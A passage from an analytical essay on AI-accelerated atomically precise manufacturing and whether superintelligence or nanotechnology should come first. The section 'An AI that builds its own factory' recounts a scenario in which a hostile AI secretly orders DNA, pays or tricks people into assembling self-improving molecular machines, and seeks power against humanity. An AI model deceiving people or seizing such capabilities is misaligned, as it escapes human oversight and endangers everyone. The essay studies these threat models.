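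| Design 100 times faster, the rest twice as fast | 1.1 years | 3.5 years |

Even if design were instant, the other work would still take two years if design's share is 80%, or seven years if it is 30%. Once AI has sped up design, it is no longer the bottleneck. In the 2.1-year programme, it takes up less than 4% of the time. Drexler predicts that design will "again be the bottleneck", but that would require later generations of machinery to be so much harder to design that AI struggled with them too.

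The example leaves out the laboratory time that good design can save. RFdiffusion's higher success rate meant that researchers had far fewer proteins to make and test. AI could also shorten the laboratory work on APM if most of that work consists of testing designs that fail, but better designs would help less if most of it consists of building new instruments and learning to run them.

AI-run laboratories would probably shorten some of the rest. They should do best with small, cheap, similar experiments, such as tests of whether proteins bind, because robots can run many at once while software chooses the next batch. Software could also take over much of the CBN procedure, which requires someone to inspect an image after every movement. But each microscope would still build one structure at a time. Working out why an experiment failed can also take longer than running it, particularly when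 the cause is a contaminated sample or a faulty part.

Making large objects is harder still. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, call scaling up "a huge technological barrier" because each step up in size adds points of failure. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) treats slow production as the main argument against building atom by atom. It proposes using today's large tools to make tiny, atomically precise machines, which would work in parallel to make the next generation. AI might design those machines, but someone would still have to build the first ones with slow tools.

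### Simple in 2015, a bottleneck in 2024

In an essay emailed to subscribers in March 2024, Drexler predicted that the design bottleneck would return. Nine years earlier, he had called hard systems simple to design. The two statements are consistent if whole factories are much harder to design than single parts.

Jones's objections suggest another way to reconcile them. If surfaces rearrange themselves and friction is higher than expected, then hard parts were never simple to design, and AI that found stable, low-friction ones would be very valuable. The CBN work is a small example. On bare silicon, the company's first tool sometimes deposited carbon and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom. After researchers changed the molecule's central atom and shortened its legs, it removed silicon in all 163 trials. Design mattered a great deal, but they needed experiments to show that it had worked.

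This defense makes Drexler's later statement more plausible, but it requires accepting that his earlier one was mistaken, as was some of the confidence behind *Nanosystems*.

AI may also be worse at designing hard machinery than proteins. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years. No comparable archive exists for diamond gears or molecular pumps, because nobody has made them. Simulations could supply some training data, but accurate quantum calculations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. They also involve approximations that someone has to check against experiments, so design cannot get very far ahead of fabrication.

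### Forecasts and signs of progress

Most of the dated forecasts predate Drexler's later view. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found that Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had the shortest timelines of the people it spoke to, at perhaps a decade for a well-funded effort. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone expected atomically precise manufacturing to take longer. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone rightly thought it extremely unlikely that the technology would pose risks within ten years.

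Advanced AI makes forecasting harder because it adds another uncertain technology. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance of AI that can do most research by 2040, a 40% chance that APM is workable at all, and a 50% chance that such AI would deliver a workable APM by then. Multiplying these gives 18%. If people working without such AI had only a 5% chance of delivering a workable APM by then, the figure would be 2%. AI makes a large difference in this example, but however good it gets, the total cannot exceed the 40% chance that APM is workable, and progress in AI is weak evidence about whether it is.

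Drexler's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1981 he correctly predicted that people would learn to design proteins. The slow progress disappointed him, however, so he seems to have expected faster results. His 2016 estimate for the printer would be easier to test than his 2014 estimate of ten years, because it includes a price as well as a duration.

In 2014 Drexler also told Beckstead that before APM matured, an informed observer would see stiffer nanostructures, mechanical systems with more moving parts, and intricate systems made from materials with a finer lattice, meaning smaller, more closely spaced building units.

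There has been some progress on each. For stiffness, the chemist Christian Schafmeister has developed small building blocks made of rings locked together so they cannot twist, though by 2016 he was struggling to fund some of the work. Besides the proteins that switch shape, researchers have made gears and rotors from DNA, but all of these are single mechanisms with few moving parts.

Progress on finer materials is easier to measure. According to Shvydun and colleagues, a typical flat DNA structure has around 200 attachment points in 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, which puts them about 7 nanometres apart. Drexler's printer would work at about 1 nanometre. CBN's carbon pairs are much finer than either, but so far they have formed only small patterns on a very cold surface, with no moving parts.

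## Which should come first if AI develops the nanotechnology?

Long before AI could design a protein, people who study catastrophic risks were asking whether advanced AI or molecular nanotechnology should come first, because both looked dangerous enough for the order to matter. If AI develops APM, as Drexler now expects, AI comes first by default, and some of the older advice no longer makes sense.

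### The case for superintelligence first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks whatever else happens.
2. Advanced nanotechnology carries a risk of its own, that people will use it in war or terrorism.
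3. A superintelligence that turned out well could reduce or remove that risk.
4. If nanotechnology comes first, people therefore have to survive both risks. If superintelligence comes first, they may only have to survive one.

He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people face it unaided, and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the nanotechnology risk to 1%, the total risk is 20.8%. It is therefore better to face superintelligence first, even though it is twice as dangerous. The whole advantage comes from step 3, because if superintelligence did nothing about nanotechnology, the total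 risk would be 28% in either order.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) reached the same conclusion in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether each technology would help people deal with the other, and thought it beside the point which was more dangerous. He expected "friendly" AI, his term for AI with goals that are good for people, to help a great deal with nanotechnology, but could not see how nanotechnology would make friendly AI any easier to build.

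In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he was less keen to hurry it. The argument for hurrying assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. Waiting could be better if researchers would use the extra time to learn how to control it. In the example above, developing nanotechnology first is safer if the delay cuts the risk from superintelligence to below 12%.

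Bostrom also separates state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a transition. He judged the present world's state risks to be low compared with the step risk of moving to superintelligence, which favours patience. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, records that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, citing the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that may explain why nobody has seen other civilisations. If that obstacle still lies ahead, the ordinary state of a technological civilisation may be more dangerous than Bostrom thought.

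### Nanotechnology would also speed up AI

Drexler expects that nanotechnology would speed up AI development, which would make waiting less attractive. In the 2015 interview with Open Philanthropy, he suggested that APM could make arrays of billions of processors very cheaply. Each would run at 1 GHz (a billion cycles a second), occupy a few cubic microns and use less than a microwatt.

A billion of them would fit into a few cubic millimetres, less than a grain of rice, and would draw up to a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, which is why Drexler named cooling as the main limit on large, fast arrays. He estimated that APM could cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of about a million, a figure he considered conservative. AI chips have become more efficient since 2015, so the gain over current hardware would probably be smaller, but still very large.

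Bostrom and Yudkowsky both consider cheap computing a danger. It makes building a powerful AI require less skill, since brute force can make up for gaps in understanding. It also does little to help people control the result. Anyone who wants nanotechnology first to gain time for AI safety has to explain how they would still gain that time despite a millionfold improvement in computing.

### Nanotechnology first, or neither soon

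Few people have argued for nanotechnology first at any length, but it is possible to build a case from parts that Bostrom and Drexler supply. One version goes through whole brain emulation, the proposed copying of a particular human brain into software:

1. Mature nanotechnology could provide both the instruments to scan a brain in enough detail and the computers to run the copy.
2. An emulation would inherit human motives, and people would understand its abilities better than those of an artificial system.
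3. The transition to superintelligence would then be slower and easier to manage.

Bostrom lists brain emulation among the likely products of molecular manufacturing, and *Superintelligence* gives the advantages in steps 2 and 3. But he also warns that research on emulation might first produce AI that borrows from the brain without faithfully copying it, which he considers unsafe. The same cheap computers would also be available to people building AI that isn't based on the brain.

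Another version is that APM could make the world richer and calmer, and that such a world might handle AI more carefully. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that APM could ease some of the pressures expected to cause conflict this century, particularly over resources, climate and economic development, but he did not draw the conclusion about AI himself. The argument also requires the world to stay calm while APM is introduced. Bostrom (2009) thought molecular nanotechnology might make weapons far more powerful than thermonuclear bombs. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists a fast arms race leading to global war among the technology's dangers, along with "radically enhanced intelligences".

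The table applies the earlier invented figures to each case.

| | Nanotechnology risk | Superintelligence risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first, and it contains nanotechnology | 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Superintelligence first, with no such help | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Nanotechnology first | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Nanotechnology first, and cheap computing rushes AI | 10% | 30% | 37% |
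| Nanotechnology first, and researchers use the time well | 10% | 10% | 19% |

The remaining option is to slow down. Treder and Phoenix thought molecular manufacturing might need some form of international regulation. For AI, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Yudkowsky explains in his chapter that such proposals are hard to carry out because one well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing it takes broad political support and stopping it requires almost everybody to cooperate.

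### When AI does the designing

In 2003, before Drexler made AI-developed nanotechnology central to his later view, Bostrom predicted that the first superintelligence would quickly develop molecular manufacturing, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He imagined a single system, quite possibly without rivals, that would also be there to keep the nanotechnology under control.

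Drexler's AI services need not include anything like that. Software that can help design a nanofactory might arrive well before any AI that people would trust to police the use of nanofactories. AI would then have come first, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted, but people would still face the dangers of nanotechnology largely unaided. This is the second row of the table, where the order no longer makes any difference.

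Drexler's current view most weakens Bostrom's advice to develop superintelligence soon, which he gave partly because nanotechnology might otherwise arrive first. If progress towards APM depends mainly on AI, speeding up AI also speeds up APM and brings both dangers closer. Bostrom's argument remains strong only if people could build APM fairly soon without advanced AI, which is closer to what Drexler believed in 2013 than to what he believes now.

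Yudkowsky's test holds up better. AI could help people inspect laboratories, find weaknesses in a defence or check a treaty, but it is still hard to see how nanotechnology would make AI safer. The argument about cheap computing also still applies, but differently. Powerful AI would already exist when APM arrived, and APM would make it cheaper to run, so the worry is less about a careless group building the first such system than about how many more would follow.

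If Drexler is right, slowing AI in general would also slow APM, but delaying only superintelligence might not. RFdiffusion and AlphaFold are narrow systems, and a ban on superintelligence could still allow researchers to build better versions of them. That might be good for medicine, but it would also mean developing nanotechnology without the superintelligence that Bostrom hoped would contain its risks.

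The length of the gap between capable AI and working nanofactories therefore matters more than which comes first. A long gap gives people time to prepare. The slow laboratory work needed to develop APM would help keep the gap long, because AI can shorten that work only so far.

### An AI that builds its own factory

Preparation might not help if the AI itself is the threat. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes how a hostile superintelligence with no body could acquire one. It would first learn to design proteins that do specified jobs. It would email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, then pay someone to mix the vials that arrived in the post, or trick someone into doing it. The mixture would form a primitive molecular machine that accepted instructions from outside and built better machines, which would build better ones.

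This is essentially Drexler's soft path, carried out in secret by an AI. Its first step looked fanciful to many people in 2008 and has now partly happened. The later steps are as uncertain for the AI as for everyone else, and to keep the project secret, it would have to find and fix its mistakes through people who did not know what they were making. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer attempts than human researchers, but nobody knows how many fewer.

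In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have goals its makers did not choose, and would defeat humanity in pursuing them. They consider molecular machinery as one means it might use, but their argument doesn't depend on it. If APM proves impossible, a misaligned superintelligence could still seek power in other ways, such as hacking, persuasion and engineered disease.

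Drexler's main concern is instead what people will ask AI to do, because he expects them to direct many AI services, none of which is trying to take over. In his 2019 report, he accepts that, without constraints, advanced AI will let people build systems that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes". Much the same applies to nanotechnology, since a service that designs whatever its client specifies will design weapons if nothing prevents it.

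### Great capabilities without a monopoly

In Section 31 of his report, Drexler argues that a powerful AI need not be able to take over. Bostrom defines a "superpower" in an area such as technology development, strategy or hacking as abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined, so at most one system can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are merely enormous by present standards. He argues that superintelligence would certainly bring supercapabilities, but that these would be superpowers only if everyone else lacked them.

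By this reasoning, an AI that could design nanoscale weapons would be far less threatening if many others could design countermeasures. Drexler has long held this idea. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann quote his remark in *Engines of Creation* that "AI systems can control AI systems". They favour the same approach, with many AI systems serving different people and checking one another.

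However, the distinction doesn't show that a monopoly is unlikely. Drexler himself says AI-driven research could open a large gap between first and second place, and that fast-improving private tools could concentrate capabilities in one leading group.

APM could make this worse. If a nanofactory could make the parts for its own copy in 17 minutes, Drexler's figure, one factory could become about 1,000 in under three hours, given enough materials, energy and cooling. Those limits would soon slow the growth, but a group a few weeks ahead might still gain an overwhelming lead in production. A small advantage in AI design would then matter much more than it does in software, where a competitor can often catch up in months.

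### Preparing defences first

Drexler proposes preparing before dangerous systems appear. In section 32, he suggests using highly capable AI services to set up defences that would protect people whatever hostile agents wanted. AI "red teams" would devise attacks in simulation, and "blue teams" would devise protection against them. The simulations would favour the attackers, and the defenders would have to win by a wide margin. People would then deploy the successful defences with ample resources and monitor what untrustworthy groups could physically do.

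He says explicitly that this is a sketch. He never mentions nanotechnology in it, but it resembles the "active shield" of *Engines of Creation*, a deployed network of machines that would detect and stop nanotechnological attacks.

Yudkowsky had already objected to the general plan in 2008, arguing that a weapon usually takes less sophistication than a defence against it. People had guns for centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and they still have no shield that can stop a nuclear explosion. Drexler can reply that the defenders would start first and have far more resources, which is a fair answer if true. Much of the plan depends on the preparation being "unopposed", as his report calls it.

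Peterson and colleagues doubt that it would stay unopposed. They accept that designers could simulate advanced nanotechnology before anyone could build it, which would create what Drexler called a "design-ahead" window for planning defences. But if one country might build it first and strike, its rivals have a reason to strike before it does, even if nobody wants a war. They favour releasing a shared defence everywhere at once, but admit they have no simple answer for how to get there. By producing better designs, AI would make the window both more useful and more frightening.

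The simulations are another weak point. Drexler says a thorough search for threats would need a good approximation to "technological completion", which means knowing nearly everything that anyone could build, at least as designs. A blue team could win every simulated battle and still lose to a real nanoscale device if the simulation modelled its friction or surface chemistry incorrectly.

The monitoring would also be intrusive. Peterson and colleagues compare the monitoring needed to prevent biological attacks with that of "a pervasive surveillance state", and expect nanotechnology to need much the same. They suggest an automated system that reveals nothing to people unless it detects agreed warning signs. That would protect privacy better, but its software would have to be extremely secure. Drexler points out that operating systems with mathematically proven security already exist, citing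 seL4. Peterson and colleagues also admire seL4 but note that the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware that are not quite true.

### Who controls the factories

In the 2015 interview, Drexler had a more concrete proposal for preventing misuse. He saw no risk of large-scale accidents, because factory machinery doesn't spread by itself, so someone would have to make dangerous products deliberately. He thought the best safeguard was to build "restricted" nanofactories, able to make only a narrow range of products, and to widen the range carefully over time. To convert a well-designed restricted factory to make weapons, someone would already need tools about as dangerous as an unrestricted factory.

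This looks sensible for factories that people buy or borrow, but it does nothing to stop a group from building its own. Drexler thought governments could probably control access to nanofactories with policies like those for nuclear weapons, but said existing policy had no effective way to stop independent development. He recommended that countries develop APM openly and together. He also worried that talking about it mainly as an arms-control problem would push governments towards needless risks, when they could be discussing energy, water and medicine.

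Drexler had no answer to the problem of independent development, and AI design services make such development easier. A group that once needed hundreds of specialists might need only a good AI system, a laboratory and a few people to run it. Restrictions would then have to cover the design services as well as the factories. A company that runs such a service on its own computers can refuse requests and keep records, but it has much less control once anyone can download the model. Monitoring laboratories and suppliers could still reveal what someone was building.

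Drexler seems never to have said whether he would prefer advanced AI or nanotechnology to come first. The 2015 interview covers the effect of APM on AI without ranking the two, and the 2019 report doesn't compare them. The closest he comes to stating a preference is when he supports building defences early, which he links to Bostrom's principle of "differential technology development", or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. That principle doesn't settle which should come first, since both AI and APM could supply defences as well as weapons.
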